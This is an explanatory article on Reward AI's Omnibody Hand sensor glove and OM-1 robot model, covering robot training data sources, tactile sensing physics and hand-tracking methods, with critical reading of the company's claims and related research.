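# Reward AI's Omnibody Hand and OM-1: teaching robots from a sensor glove

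## What Reward AI announced, and why robots need human demonstrations

The Omnibody Hand is a sensor glove that records how a person handles objects. OM-1 is an AI model that learns from those recordings how to move a robot. Both come from Reward AI, a robotics startup, and are part of a wider effort to teach robots from people doing ordinary work with their own hands. The more common method is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely while a computer records what the robot does.

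Two technology news sites covered the glove and the model on 17 September 2026. Darth Sahara (2026) reported the launch for the Russian site iXBT in *Reward AI представила перчатку для обучения роботов на человеческих движениях*, and Дорошенко did the same for the Ukrainian site Gagadget in *Рукавичка замість коду*. Both drew on Reward AI's own material, which includes a video titled "OM-1: Frontier Robot Intelligence Learned Firsthand from Humans". The articles agree on almost every point, so together they give only the company's account. According to that account, the glove senses touch and grip as well as movement, OM-1 learns a new task from less than 30 minutes of recordings, and the same model can control robots as different as industrial arms and humanoids.

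Further detail comes from *Reward AI发布OM-1，仅从人类数据学习直接操控机器人* (元气补给占, 2026), a self-published column on the Chinese portal Sina dated 15 September, which is a weaker source than the news reports. The column traces Reward AI to DexCap, a Stanford University project that built a portable system for capturing fine finger movements. It describes the Omnibody Hand as a wearable device with seven degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) that people keep on while they work, cook or tidy up. The demonstration video, shown at real speed, has robots mixing a drink, folding clothes and pulling out a network cable, and four arms packing a phone together. Pulling out the cable is harder than it sounds, because the robot has to press a small latch in the right place to release it. The columnist also noticed one arm making up for another's mistake, and robots that tried again after a disturbance or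 stopped when their surroundings had changed too much. Such a video shows that a robot did the task at least once, but not how often it succeeds. Reward AI has not announced a price or launch date.

### A plug and a socket

Suppose a person wearing such a glove puts a plug into a wall socket. The recording is a demonstration. For each instant, it contains the sensor readings, such as a camera image and the pressure on the fingertips, and what the hand did next, such as move forward two centimetres, turn slightly or push. To do the same job, a robot needs a rule for choosing its next movement from its sensor readings, which roboticists call a policy. The policy is now usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers.

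Imitation learning sets those numbers from demonstrations. A training program feeds the policy the readings from one instant, compares the movement the policy predicts with the movement the person made, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this for every instant of every demonstration. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), a survey of where robot training data might come from, calls this direct copying of an expert "behavioural cloning".

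In its basic form, the method doesn't measure whether the plug went in. The policy copies movements, and a small early error can ruin a later step. Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose robot models, gives the example of fitting a portafilter, the handled metal basket that holds the coffee, into an espresso machine. Its base model, which learned by imitation, struggles with this, and a failure may come from the robot having grasped the portafilter at the wrong angle much earlier. Similarly, if the gripper holds a plug crookedly, the plug will meet the socket crookedly, however well the policy has copied the final push.

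In reinforcement learning, the robot makes many attempts and a program gives each one a score, called the reward (1 if the plug is fully in, 0 if it isn't). Training then makes the movements that led to a high score more likely. Because a single score at the end doesn't show which movements helped, Physical Intelligence trains a second model to estimate how promising the situation is at any moment, and a movement counts as good if the estimate rises after it. A robot that begins with random movements may never get the plug into the socket, which leaves it no success to learn from. A few demonstrations get it past that point, which is one reason human examples remain useful even when the robot learns mostly by trial and error.

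A robot's embodiment is its particular body, meaning its arms, grippers, sensors and motors. The person in the example has five soft fingers, while the robot may have two metal ones at the end of an arm that bends in different places. The demonstration records what a hand did, but it doesn't fully show what a gripper should do. This difference between the two bodies is called the embodiment gap, and sources of training data differ mainly in how large it is.

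### Why the data is scarce

Language models had an enormous supply of examples from the start. Potter notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Potter also cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that puts the stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion tokens, a thousand times as many. Text also needs little preparation. A program can hide what comes next at any point in a passage and have the model predict it, so one passage yields many training examples.

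Robots have no comparable stock of data. A web page about wiring a plug has words and perhaps photographs, but it doesn't record how hard the fingers pressed or how the wrist turned. Researchers have had to make such recordings themselves, and for a long time they made very few. In IBM Think's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, Karl Pertsch says the largest research datasets of around 2023 held a few tens of hours. Pertsch helped organise Open X, a project in which laboratories pooled their robot recordings. It brought together about 2,000 hours, which was a big step for the field but is still roughly what one person works in a year.

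Waiting for robots in use to supply the data does not help much either. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) argues that people will buy a robot only once it is useful, but making it useful takes data that exists only once enough people use it. Makers of self-driving cars avoided this problem because people buy cars even without autonomy and produce driving data every day, whereas nobody has a reason to buy a robot arm that cannot yet do anything. Dream Labs has an interest in this diagnosis because it sells a model that it presents as a solution, but the contrast with cars is fair.

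### Four places to get it

Potter's survey starts with teleoperation, historically one of the most common methods. A person uses controls to make a robot fold a shirt or pour water from a pitcher, while a computer records the robot's state and camera images. For the plug, the data would come from the same robot that must later do the job, so every recorded movement is one it can make, and there is no embodiment gap. This advantage is large enough that companies still run what Potter calls data collection factories, full of people whose only job is to steer robots through tasks.

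The main drawback is cost. Every hour of data requires a robot and a person to operate it, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. The robots are quickly getting cheaper. *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk* (Plappert, 2026) describes a setup with an industrial-grade arm, two cameras and teleoperation controls that cost under €5,000, before tax and computing costs. A tabletop setup that Plappert used at OpenAI around 2019 cost roughly ten times as much. Dream Labs puts the price of a capable two-armed kit at as little as $2,000. Collecting data is still expensive, though, because the operator's time hasn't become cheaper in the same way.

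Teleoperation also handles touch poorly. Potter points out that the operator often can't feel the object, which makes control clumsy and the data worse for delicate work. Proception, a company with its own sensor glove, also says that because the operator doesn't touch the object, the recording often lacks the small pressure adjustments a hand makes without thought. This argument helps Proception sell its product, but Potter has no such product and agrees. Plugging something in shows why touch matters, since people find the holes of a socket largely by feel.

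Wearable and handheld devices record demonstrations without a robot. The person does the task directly, at normal speed, and the cost consists of the device, the wearer's time and the data processing. What a device records depends on its sensors. *MIT researchers channel AI to turn hand gestures into robot training data* (Ngowi, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes an ultrasound wristband from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that tracks the movement of muscles, tendons and ligaments. It captures hand motion but has no sensor where the fingers touch the object. In *OSMO*, Yin, Qi and colleagues (2025) put 12 touch sensors across the fingertips and palm of an open-source glove, arguing that video alone cannot capture the contact signals that skilled handling depends on. Like the OSMO glove, the Omnibody Hand has touch sensors.

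The best evidence that recordings from wearables can work at scale comes from Generalist, another robotics company. According to The Robot Report, Generalist trained the base versions of its models GEN-0 and GEN-1 without any robot data, using recordings from low-cost devices that people wore during millions of activities. Generalist says its dataset contains over half a million hours, about 250 times as much as Open X. However, these recordings include no joint angles for any robot, and a given robot arm may not be able to follow the path that the person's hand took.

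Ordinary video needs even less equipment, and the collections are larger still. Dyna Robotics (2026) reports training its model DYNA-2 on more than a million hours of video, or about 170 years of waking life, filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task. Video already online is free to watch but poorly suited to training robots, because it rarely shows tasks such as putting a plug into a socket. USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, observes that people post what is interesting, while the chores they would like to hand to a robot are mostly dull.

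So companies pay people to film chores, but the footage needs work before a model can train on it. An unnamed industry expert estimated that an hour of video costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits*, which cites the newsletter ChinaTalk. If this one person's estimate is even roughly right, preparing the video costs much more than filming it. Preparation also cannot restore what the camera did not record. A video of the plug shows a hand closing and the plug going in, but the fingers hide the point of contact, and the force of the push is barely visible. The same article notes that EgoScale, a research project that reported gains from training on human video, also used matched demonstrations by people and robots, followed by further training on robots.

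Most of the work in simulation requires neither a person nor a physical robot. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how the humanoid maker Figure taught its Figure 02 robot to walk. Engineers built a digital copy of the robot in a physics simulator and had it try to walk millions of times, with reinforcement learning after each attempt. The resulting model also worked on the physical robot. Figure said it obtained years of simulated experience in a few hours. This approach mainly requires computing and engineers' time, and a program can read every simulated position and force exactly.

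But those exact forces are simulated, and they help only as far as the simulation resembles the real world. Walking on a floor tolerates some differences between the two. A plug that scrapes along the edge of a socket, or a latch that bends before it gives, depends on friction and flexing that simulators reproduce less well. Simulations can also start from human demonstrations. MIT's *Simulation-based pipeline tailors training data for dexterous robots* describes PhysicsGen, a system that turns a few dozen demonstrations by people in virtual-reality headsets into nearly 3,000 simulated ones for each type of robot. The contact forces in the resulting data still come from the simulator.

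Compared with these alternatives, Reward AI is making a strong claim. According to 元气补给占, OM-1 trains only on recordings of people, then runs directly on desktop arms, industrial arms and humanoids, with no teleoperation, no data from the robot and no adjustment for each machine. EgoScale did need robot data. Generalist says it did without robot data for its base model, but the finished GEN-1 adds further training, including reinforcement learning. Reward AI's system still needs information about the robot's body, which the company says a separate controller handles.

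A person does the task wearing the glove, which records images, touch signals, the distance between the fingers and the path of the hand. OM-1 trains on these recordings. When a robot later attempts the task, OM-1 receives the same kinds of signals, presumably from sensors on the robot, and outputs the movement's direction and speed, the force, and the timing of key events such as the grasp. A low-level controller, a faster program that Reward AI trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, carries out those commands on the particular robot and corrects for delays and outside disturbances. The robot's motors then move the arm and close the gripper on the plug.

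## What the glove records about touch and grip

The Omnibody Hand combines tactile sensors, which measure contact and its force, with proximity sensors and cameras. Darth Sahara and Дорошенко both report that these capture a grasp from the hand's approach to how and how hard it grips, and that OM-1 also receives the distance between the fingers. Neither writer says what kind of tactile sensor the glove has, how many there are or where they sit. Still, the example of picking up a drinking glass makes the role of each type of sensor fairly clear.

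### One grasp, from approach to release

The tactile sensors have nothing to measure until the hand touches the glass. Before then, the cameras show where the glass is and how the hand turns towards it, and their global shutters keep fast movement from distorting the picture. Over the last few centimetres the fingers begin to block the view, but a proximity sensor can measure the gap to a nearby surface. Such sensors often send out infrared light and measure how much returns. This is harder with a clear glass, because most of the light passes through. The proximity signal adds to the demonstration a record of when the person slowed down before contact.

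The tactile reading jumps when the hand first touches the glass. This jump in force marks the timing of the grasp, which OM-1 has to predict, more sharply than an image does. With sensors on several fingers, the recording also shows whether the thumb touched first, in which case it may have pushed the glass a little. The distance between the fingers at first contact gives the width of the glass.

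As the person squeezes the glass, the force rises but the distance between the fingers barely changes, because glass is stiff. With a paper cup, the fingers would keep moving closer together. A policy therefore benefits from both signals, since it needs force to tell a loose grip on the glass from a firm one and needs distance as well to tell the glass from the cup.

The lift is where friction matters. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a review of how robots use touch, distinguishes two parts of the force at a fingertip. The normal force presses straight into the surface, and the shear force, or tangential force, acts along it. While the glass stands on the table, the shear force can be close to zero. Once the glass leaves the table, its weight pulls downwards along the skin of the fingers, and only friction holds it up. The grip holds as long as

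shear force ≤ μ × normal force

where μ, the friction coefficient, is a number that depends on the two surfaces. A glass of 0.3 kg weighs about 2.9 newtons (N). If a finger and thumb hold it from opposite sides, each carries half of that, roughly 1.5 N. With a coefficient of 0.5, each must press with at least 1.5 ÷ 0.5, or about 3 N. If the glass is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.3, each needs about 5 N.

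Now suppose the person grips with 4 N on each side while someone pours in 0.2 kg of water. At 4 N, friction can support up to 2 N of shear force per finger. The full glass would need about 2.5 N, so it starts to slip when roughly half the water is in. Until then, a sensor that measures only normal force would read a steady 4 N. A shear sensor would show the load climbing from 1.5 N towards the limit, which is the warning needed to tighten the grip in time. People tighten their grip without thinking, and if the glove measures shear, the demonstration records both the growing load and their response. Otherwise, it records the tighter grip without the load that prompted it.

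Robots do run into this problem. *TacO* (2026), which compared tactile sensors across several tasks, had robots pick up light and heavy objects whose weights could not be judged from camera images. Policies without touch tended to close the gripper to an average width for both, while policies with touch learned a different width for each.

When the person puts the glass down, the table takes over the weight and the shear force falls. The fingers can then safely open. A millimetre gap between the glass and the table is hard to see on camera. As the hand lets go, the tactile readings return to zero and the distance between the fingers grows.

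### How tactile sensors work

Most tactile sensors contain something soft that changes shape under pressure, and they differ in how they measure the change. In a resistive sensor, pressure changes how easily current flows through a material. These sensors are thin, flexible and easy to make, and an array of them gives a detailed map of pressure. *PanoTac* (2026), which presents a new tactile sensor, notes that these arrays cannot directly measure shear.

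A capacitive sensor has two conducting plates with a soft insulating layer between them. Force pushes the plates closer together or shifts one sideways, and either movement changes how much electric charge they store at a given voltage. These sensors can be thin and very sensitive, and some recent designs measure force in several directions. However, the relation between charge and force isn't linear and varies from one sensor to the next, so each sensor needs its own calibration, which *PanoTac* lists as one of their practical difficulties.

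Magnetic sensors use a soft patch filled with magnetic particles, mounted above a small chip that measures magnetic fields. Pressing the patch moves the particles closer to the chip, and dragging it moves them sideways, so one sensor can detect both normal and shear force. Each chip covers one spot, so the map of contact is coarse. According to *Tactile Robotics* (2025), outside magnetic fields can also seriously disturb the readings.

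The fourth type has a tiny camera behind a soft gel. When an object presses into the gel, the camera photographs the dent, and from the picture software can estimate the object's shape, the forces and any slipping. The sensor captures excellent detail, but the camera needs some distance from the gel, which makes the sensor thick, and the gel wears away with use. This type is popular on robot grippers but less suited to a glove, which has to bend with the hand.

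According to *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation*, sensors that can measure shear are much less common than those that measure only normal force. It is unclear whether the Omnibody Hand can measure shear, but for tasks like holding the glass, that ability matters more than the number of sensors.

### What video leaves out

As with the plug, the fingers hide the contact. The glass doesn't bend, so a video of the lift looks much the same whether they press with 3 N or 6 N. Yin and colleagues give the example of dicing a carrot, where many different forces on the knife look almost the same on video. *Learning Physical Interaction* (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning with touch and force, adds that contact can also deform an object, so its state changes while the hand is hiding it.

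Video does contain some clues about touch, though, such as a sponge flattening, a finger pad spreading or an object sliding against the hand. *Imagining the Sense of Touch* (2026) describes a system that uses such clues to generate artificial touch signals from camera images. In many of its tests, these signals provided a large part of the benefit of real touch sensors.

*Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) used touch data to train a policy that then ran on cameras alone. Its average success rate on physical tasks was 72.5%, compared with 50% for a policy trained without touch data. Recorded touch may therefore be useful even for a robot without touch sensors. Touch sensors on the robot still help when the view is poor. In a test with the brightness of the camera images halved and 20 attempts per policy on each of four tasks, a policy with touch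 succeeded in about 74% of attempts and a camera-only policy in about 39%. Both had difficulty plugging in a USB connector, with success rates of 20% and 5%.

### Wiping a whiteboard with OSMO

The OSMO glove, which Yin and colleagues presented in December 2025, is the most similar to the Omnibody Hand among devices with a full published account of their sensors and tests. Its 12 magnetic sensors measure force along three axes, over a range of 0.3 N to 80 N. The material is thin enough for the wearer to feel objects through it.

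Packing magnets so close together causes crosstalk, in which one sensor picks up its neighbours' signals. To measure it, the researchers put the glove on a robot hand that waved its fingers without touching anything. With one magnetic chip per sensor and no shielding, the thumb sensor showed average noise of 157 microteslas, a unit of magnetic field strength. A force of 1 newton gives a signal of around 300 microteslas, so moving the fingers could look like a touch of about half a newton.

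The researchers added a metal shield and a second chip to each sensor. Both chips pick up much the same outside disturbance, so subtracting one reading from the other removes part of it. Across their tests, the two changes cut noise by 57% on average. But they increased noise in the direction perpendicular to the sensor, where noise on the thumb rose from about 3 to 143 microteslas as the fingers moved.

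For the main experiment, a person wearing the glove wiped marker off a whiteboard with a sponge. The team recorded 140 demonstrations, about two hours of data, while one camera filmed the scene. They trained policies on this data alone and ran them on a robot arm whose hand wore the same glove. Each policy had 12 attempts of 90 seconds each, on two marker patterns in different places.

A policy given only the robot's joint positions erased 27% of the marker on average. Adding the camera raised this to 56%, and adding the fingertip sensors raised it to 72%. The last figure is the average share of marked pixels that disappeared, not the share of attempts in which the robot cleaned the board, although Yin and colleagues call it a success rate.

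The results for the two better policies also had a spread of nearly 30 percentage points between attempts. With only 12 attempts each, a gap of 16 points could be partly luck. The types of failure are better evidence that touch helped. Without it, the robot often pressed too lightly or unevenly, or lost hold of the sponge. These failures disappeared with touch. But every policy, including the one with touch, left parts of the pattern without trying to wipe them. The researchers put this down to small errors in estimating the position of the person's hand, converting its movement for the robot and aligning the camera. Such errors send the robot's hand to the wrong place, which touch could not correct.

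### Grip force and outside force in OmniUMI

When someone wipes a board with a sponge, their fingers squeeze the sponge and the sponge presses on the board. OSMO's fingertip sensors measure a mixture of these two forces. In *OmniUMI*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured them separately with a portable, handheld gripper, along with ordinary cameras and a camera-based tactile sensor.

The gripper has a motor, and the current through the motor shows how hard the gripper squeezes. Multiplying the current by a constant for that motor gives the turning force, and dividing that by the effective radius of the gears gives the grip force. For example, a current of 1 ampere, a constant of 0.05 newton-metres per ampere and a radius of 1 cm give a grip force of 5 N. The gripper therefore doesn't need delicate force sensors on its fingertips, whereas *In-the-Wild Compliant Manipulation with UMI-FT*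 (2026) uses them on a similar handheld device. A glove without motors must measure force where the fingers touch, because it has no motor current to measure.

A separate sensor measures the force between the gripper and the outside world. It also registers the gripper's own weight, which pulls on the sensor at a different angle whenever the person tilts the device. Across ten still positions, this changed the reading by up to 6.7 N, more than twice the weight of the glass in the earlier example. The software has to calculate and subtract the weight before the readings are much use.

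Luo and colleagues also compared ways of recording demonstrations. People using the handheld device pressed on a whiteboard much as they did with their bare hands. With teleoperation, they took longer and their force fluctuated, which supports Potter's complaint that teleoperation handles touch poorly.

To find out whether the extra signals helped a robot, the team trained policies with and without each one:

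| Task | Signal added | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift and place a full bottle of water | Grip force | 0% | 100% |
| Wipe a whiteboard, leaving at most 5% of the marks | Outside force | 0% | 100% |
| Wipe a whiteboard, leaving at most half of the marks | Outside force | 60% | 100% |
| Drop the inner of two nested cups and keep the outer one | Touch images | 20% | 100% |

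The policy let the bottle from the earlier friction example slip every time when it had no grip force input. The cups test the opposite skill, since the robot has to loosen its grip just enough to drop one transparent cup while holding the other.

These differences are much larger than OSMO's, but the paper doesn't give the number of attempts. Every success rate is a multiple of 20%, so each policy may have had as few as five attempts. The researchers also chose each task to depend on the signal they then removed, so the table shows that the signals can matter a great deal, but not how often they would matter in a kitchen or a factory. The handheld device gave more natural recordings, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated how much this improved the robot's performance.

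### Where touch adds little

*Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) reports that touch brought the largest gains in tasks with demanding contact when the robot had no wrist camera. The gains were smaller when the robot only had to place an object or when a wrist camera was added. The experiments used one robot and one type of sensor, but the finding is relevant to the Omnibody Hand because it has its own cameras. Their close-up images may already supply some of the information that the tactile sensors would add.

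Touch sensors also miss contact outside the area they cover. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) had robots screw a nut onto a bolt, and the robots banged the back of a gripper finger into the object whether or not their policies used touch. The sensors covered only the inside of the fingertips, so they couldn't detect the collision. OSMO has similar gaps because it has no sensors on the middle and lower parts of the fingers.

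Sometimes the extra data makes a policy worse. On one task in *ContactBench 1.0*, both policies with touch did worse than their camera-only versions, largely because they stopped too early. In *TacO*, one of the sensors led to worse results than vision alone when the robot picked up and placed objects. But all the sensors helped with inserting a plug, where the robot used vision to grasp and roughly align the plug, and touch for the final push.

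### Drift, wear and different hands

For recordings from different days and people to work as one dataset, the same force should give about the same reading. Soft materials make that difficult. *Visible Touch* (2026) pressed a magnetic sensor to 24 N and released it six times. At the same force, the reading differed by about 13% of the full scale depending on whether the pressure was rising or falling. This effect, called hysteresis, followed the same pattern in every cycle, so a model could in principle learn to allow for it. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025) lists low hysteresis as a strength of magnetic sensors, which suggests that the problem depends heavily on the design.

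Readings can also drift while nothing touches the sensor. *Visible Touch* left its sensor alone for 30 minutes, and 26 of its 27 channels stayed within 20 microteslas of their starting values. The other channel moved by 55 microteslas and settled after about ten minutes. This is reassuring for a short recording session, but the sensor may drift more when it is worn on a warm hand that keeps picking things up.

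The glove's soft surface eventually wears out, and replacing it can change the sensor's readings. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* found that replacing its low-cost pads changed their resting value. *UniForce* (2026) notes that policies trained with one sensor generally don't carry over directly to another, or even to the same sensor with a different skin. A company that collects demonstrations with many gloves over many months would have to correct for these changes, or the policy may treat a new pad as a change in grip.

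Differences between people's hands also affect the readings. A tight glove may squeeze the sensors before the wearer touches anything, and on a small hand a sensor may sit beside the point of contact. Partly for this reason, OSMO leaves the middle of each finger free of sensors, so that the fabric can stretch there while the fingertip sensors stay in place. Its software also rescales each signal to the range typical of the recordings. Recording the open hand for a few seconds and subtracting that reading would remove a constant offset but would not correct for a misplaced sensor. The tests of OSMO compare policies rather than wearers, and neither article on the Omnibody Hand explains how Reward AI adjusts the glove for a new person.

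## How the glove tracks a fast-moving hand

Touch sensors show when and how hard the fingers press, but not where the hand is. *VICON* (2026), which presents a system for tracking hands and objects, points out that software needs the hand's position to work out which part of an object the fingers are touching. The hand's path also matters because the robot learns to copy it.

If a person pushes a plug straight forward while the sideways tracking error grows from zero to 10 mm, the recording shows a sideways movement that the person never made. A policy trained to imitate the recording copies that movement. A constant error does less harm if the policy predicts changes in position, because shifting the whole path by 10 mm leaves those changes the same. The policy in *HiFi-UMI* (2026), which describes a wearable recording system with glove-like grippers, makes this kind of prediction.

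Bad tracking made policies worse in *Imitating What Works* (2026), which trained robots on the paths of objects in videos of people. Some of the paths were badly wrong, so the researchers replayed them in simulation and threw out those that failed with every grasp. Most of these came from motion blur or from something hiding the object. Throwing out recordings also leaves less training data. *Kinematic Interface for the Wild* (2026) cites a finding that less than 60% of recordings from the original UMI, a handheld gripper with a camera, survived processing. At that rate, half an hour of demonstrations would leave under 18 minutes of training data.

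According to Darth Sahara and Дорошенко, Reward AI tracks the hand by combining visual-inertial tracking, which uses cameras and motion sensors, with electromagnetic positioning, which uses a magnetic field. Both techniques are well established, but the articles give no further detail about either.

### Cameras and motion sensors

Visual-inertial tracking starts with features that stay still, such as the corner of a table or the head of a screw. Software finds the same features in successive images. When the camera moves right, they shift left, and near ones shift more than far ones. The software uses these shifts to calculate how the camera moved and turned. Images from a single camera aren't enough to determine how far it moved, because a short movement past a small table produces the same images as a long movement past a large one. A second camera at a known distance from the first provides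 the missing scale, and a motion sensor can too.

Motion sensors also track the hand between images. The cameras in *HiFi-UMI* take 25 images per second, so a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 80 mm from one image to the next. The motion sensors tested on a walking robot in *Sensor Configuration Matters* (Corlito, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) deliver 100 or 200 readings per second. A gyroscope measures how fast the device is turning, and an accelerometer measures its acceleration, mixed with the effect of gravity. The software subtracts gravity, adds up the acceleration over time to get velocity, and adds up the velocity to get position.

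Small errors add up as well. If the accelerometer has a bias, meaning that it always reads slightly too high or too low, the position error after a time t is

position error = ½ × bias × t²

A bias of 0.05 m/s² causes a position error of only 0.04 mm in the 1/25 of a second between two images, but 25 mm after one second and 100 mm after two. Overestimating the glove's tilt by 0.3° has the same effect, because it leaves about 0.05 m/s² of gravity in the calculated acceleration. Motion sensors therefore track the hand very well between two images but poorly when they have to replace the camera for a second or more.

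A program called a filter combines the camera images with the motion-sensor readings. It uses the readings to predict where each feature should appear in the next image, compares the prediction with the actual image, and corrects its estimate of the position. The filter in *FAST-LIVO-RS* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), used for robot navigation, also estimates the motion sensors' biases. If the predictions keep missing in the same direction, the filter attributes part of the error to bias and subtracts that bias from later readings, which slows the drift the next time the camera view fails.

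A filter works through the recording in order, while an optimiser adjusts many positions together to best fit all the images and motion readings, so a clear image can also correct the positions before it. *RoboCap-10k* (2026), a dataset recorded with head-worn cameras, found that this kind of processing after the session was roughly twice as accurate as the live estimate. Training data isn't needed in real time, so Reward AI could process the glove's recordings in the same way.

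### What speed does to an image

If a camera on the glove takes 5 ms to gather light for an image and the glove moves at 2 m/s, the camera travels 10 mm during the exposure and nearby features blur. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but lets in less light. Meta's *Use Fast Motion Mode*, a guide for developers of headset apps, warns that the headset's setting for fast hands works less well in dim rooms for this reason, and may also make the tracked hand jitter.

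Fast rotation is even harder to track. *RoboCap* (2026), which presents a head-worn recording device, reports that the device's image tracking fails when rotation exceeds roughly 500° per second. At that speed, a quarter turn takes 0.18 seconds. Some gyroscopes also reach their measurement limit at about that speed, so the motion sensors may fail when the camera does.

Speed causes a separate problem in cameras with a rolling shutter, which expose an image one row at a time. If the last row is exposed 15 ms after the first, a camera moving at 2 m/s travels 30 mm in between. Software that assumes a single camera position for the whole image will then misinterpret how features shift in the image. The Omnibody Hand's cameras avoid this problem with global shutters, which expose all rows at once, though the image can still blur.

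Corlito and colleagues compared rolling and global shutters on a four-legged robot and found that tracking failed much less with global shutters. Their cameras also differed in make, resolution and frame rate, so the shutter may not explain the whole difference. Software can correct for a rolling shutter. Zhu and colleagues calculate a separate camera position for each row of the image, which made their system about as accurate as an earlier one using a global-shutter camera. But both systems also had a laser scanner to measure distances, which would be awkward to fit on a glove.

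A higher frame rate reduces how far the hand moves between images. In *MonoEgo*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) record demonstrations with a global-shutter camera at 90 images per second, which cuts that distance from 80 mm to 22 mm at the same hand speed. They say their system's accuracy during movement still needs study.

Cameras can lose track of even a slow hand. *HiFi-UMI* notes that the hand or the object it holds routinely blocks the view of a camera on the wrist. *DexWild* (2025), which records people's hands to train robots, says wrist tracking can also fail when someone opens a drawer. The drawer front moves with the hand, so if it fills the image, its features hardly shift and the hand seems still.

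Cameras around the room can also lose track of the hand. *Fiber Optic Sensing Glove for High Performance Dexterous Manipulation Capture* (2026) compared its glove with a motion-capture system that follows markers on the hand. While people handled objects, at least one marker was out of view in 34% of the samples. Grasping the handle of a coffee cup was enough to make the motion capture fail.

### Tracking with a magnetic field

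Electromagnetic tracking doesn't need a line of sight. A source sends current through three coils at right angles to one another, and each coil produces a magnetic field. A small receiver on the hand also has three coils. As XVRWiki's *Electromagnetic 3D tracking system* explains, each receiver coil picks up a signal from each source coil, which gives nine measurements. The strength of the signals depends mainly on the receiver's distance from the source, and the pattern across the nine depends on its direction and orientation. Software uses these measurements to calculate the receiver's position and orientation, with three numbers for each.

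Wood, plastic and the hand itself barely affect the field, so the method still works inside a wooden drawer. Each reading gives the position independently of earlier ones, so errors don't build up as they do with an accelerometer. MANUS, which sells motion-capture gloves, lists both points as advantages, and they follow from how the method works. *DexWild* uses electromagnetic sensing for the fingertips and a camera for the wrist.

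The main limit is range. At distances well beyond the size of the coils, the field falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves one eighth of the signal. The position error grows faster still. For a small error in the signal,

position error ≈ (distance ÷ 3) × (signal error ÷ signal)

If the electrical noise stays the same, doubling the distance doubles the first factor and multiplies the second by eight, so the position error becomes 16 times as large. A tracker with an error of 0.5 mm at 30 cm would have an error of 8 mm at 60 cm. Better electronics and larger coils extend the range but don't remove the limit. VRARWiki gives the accuracy of a standard commercial source as 0.76 mm, but only within about 75 cm, roughly the length of an arm.

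The other problem is metal, which is common in the kitchens and factories where a glove like this would be useful. A changing magnetic field drives currents through nearby metal, and these currents produce their own fields. Steel can also distort the field directly. Mittmann, Seitel and colleagues (2019), in *Navigierte Interventionen im Kopf- und Halsbereich*, tested a tracker for surgical instruments that had a mean position error of 0.59 mm in the standard set-up. One type of stainless steel caused an error of 4.82 mm and another only 0.10 mm, so it is hard to predict how much error a particular sink or pan will cause.

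The range also makes the placement of the source important. A source on a table gives positions relative to the table, but the wearer has to stay close to it. A source on the body moves with the wearer, so something else has to track it. *MI-Poser* (2023) put the source in a pair of augmented-reality glasses and a receiver on each wrist. The magnetic field gave the position of the wrists relative to the head, and visual-inertial tracking in the glasses gave the position of the head in the room. This would suit people who wear the Omnibody Hand while they cook or tidy up, but neither article gives the location of Reward AI's source.

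### Combining the two

Blur, blank walls and blocked views don't affect a magnetic field, while metal and distance from the source don't distort a camera image. The two methods therefore tend to fail in different situations, and a filter can lean on whichever is working better. The standard way is to weight each estimate by one over the square of its expected error. For two positions x₁ and x₂ with expected errors σ₁ and σ₂,

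combined position = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose the hand reaches quickly into a wooden drawer. The images are dark and blurred, so visual-inertial tracking has an expected error of 20 mm, compared with 4 mm for the electromagnetic tracker. The electromagnetic position therefore gets 96% of the weight. Later, the hand moves slowly over a steel worktop in good light. The expected errors are now 2 mm for visual-inertial tracking and 8 mm for the electromagnetic tracker, so the visual-inertial position gets 94% of the weight. If the steel shifts the electromagnetic reading by 10 mm, the combined position moves by about 0.6 mm.

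The expected errors have to be realistic, though. If the filter still used an expected error of 2 mm for the electromagnetic tracker above the steel, both positions would get equal weight and the combined position would be 5 mm off, which is worse than using the cameras alone. This mistake is easy to make because readings distorted by metal can be wrong without being noisy.

*Leveraging Spatial Uncertainty for Online Error Compensation in EMT* (2020) studied how to spot such errors. The researchers collected tracking data in a laboratory and in operating rooms, placed an X-ray machine nearby to distort the field, and trained a model to correct the positions. The model also estimated its own uncertainty, which was linearly related to tracking accuracy. A filter could use an estimate like this to give distorted readings less weight. It could also compare the two methods whenever both should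 be working, since a large disagreement means at least one is wrong.

Extra sensors can make tracking worse in other ways. Corlito and colleagues found that adding motion-sensor data made some camera-based methods less reliable under the hard shocks of a walking robot. A hand that hammers or drops a pan on a stove also produces shocks, though smaller ones. Also, if the camera and the electromagnetic tracker are 10 ms out of step, a hand moving at 2 m/s appears in two places 20 mm apart. *HiFi-UMI* starts all its sensors with a shared electrical signal and keeps them synchronized to within 40 microseconds, which reduces this error to less than 0.1 mm.

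In some situations, such as a quick reach into a steel cabinet, both methods fail. The glove then relies on its motion sensors alone, and the position estimate drifts as in the earlier example, by 25 mm after one second.

### The 60% figure

Darth Sahara and Дорошенко both report that the combined system had a 60% lower mean error in high-speed tests. In both languages, the wording literally means the mean error of the "migration of a given point", which isn't a standard measure of tracking accuracy. It may be translated from an English phrase about the drift of a fixed point. In a test of that kind, a person would touch a marked spot, move the hand about quickly and touch the spot again, and the error would be the distance between the two recorded positions. Electromagnetic tracking should do well in such a test because its errors don't build up. But the result would be weak evidence of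 accuracy during the movement, which the robot also copies.

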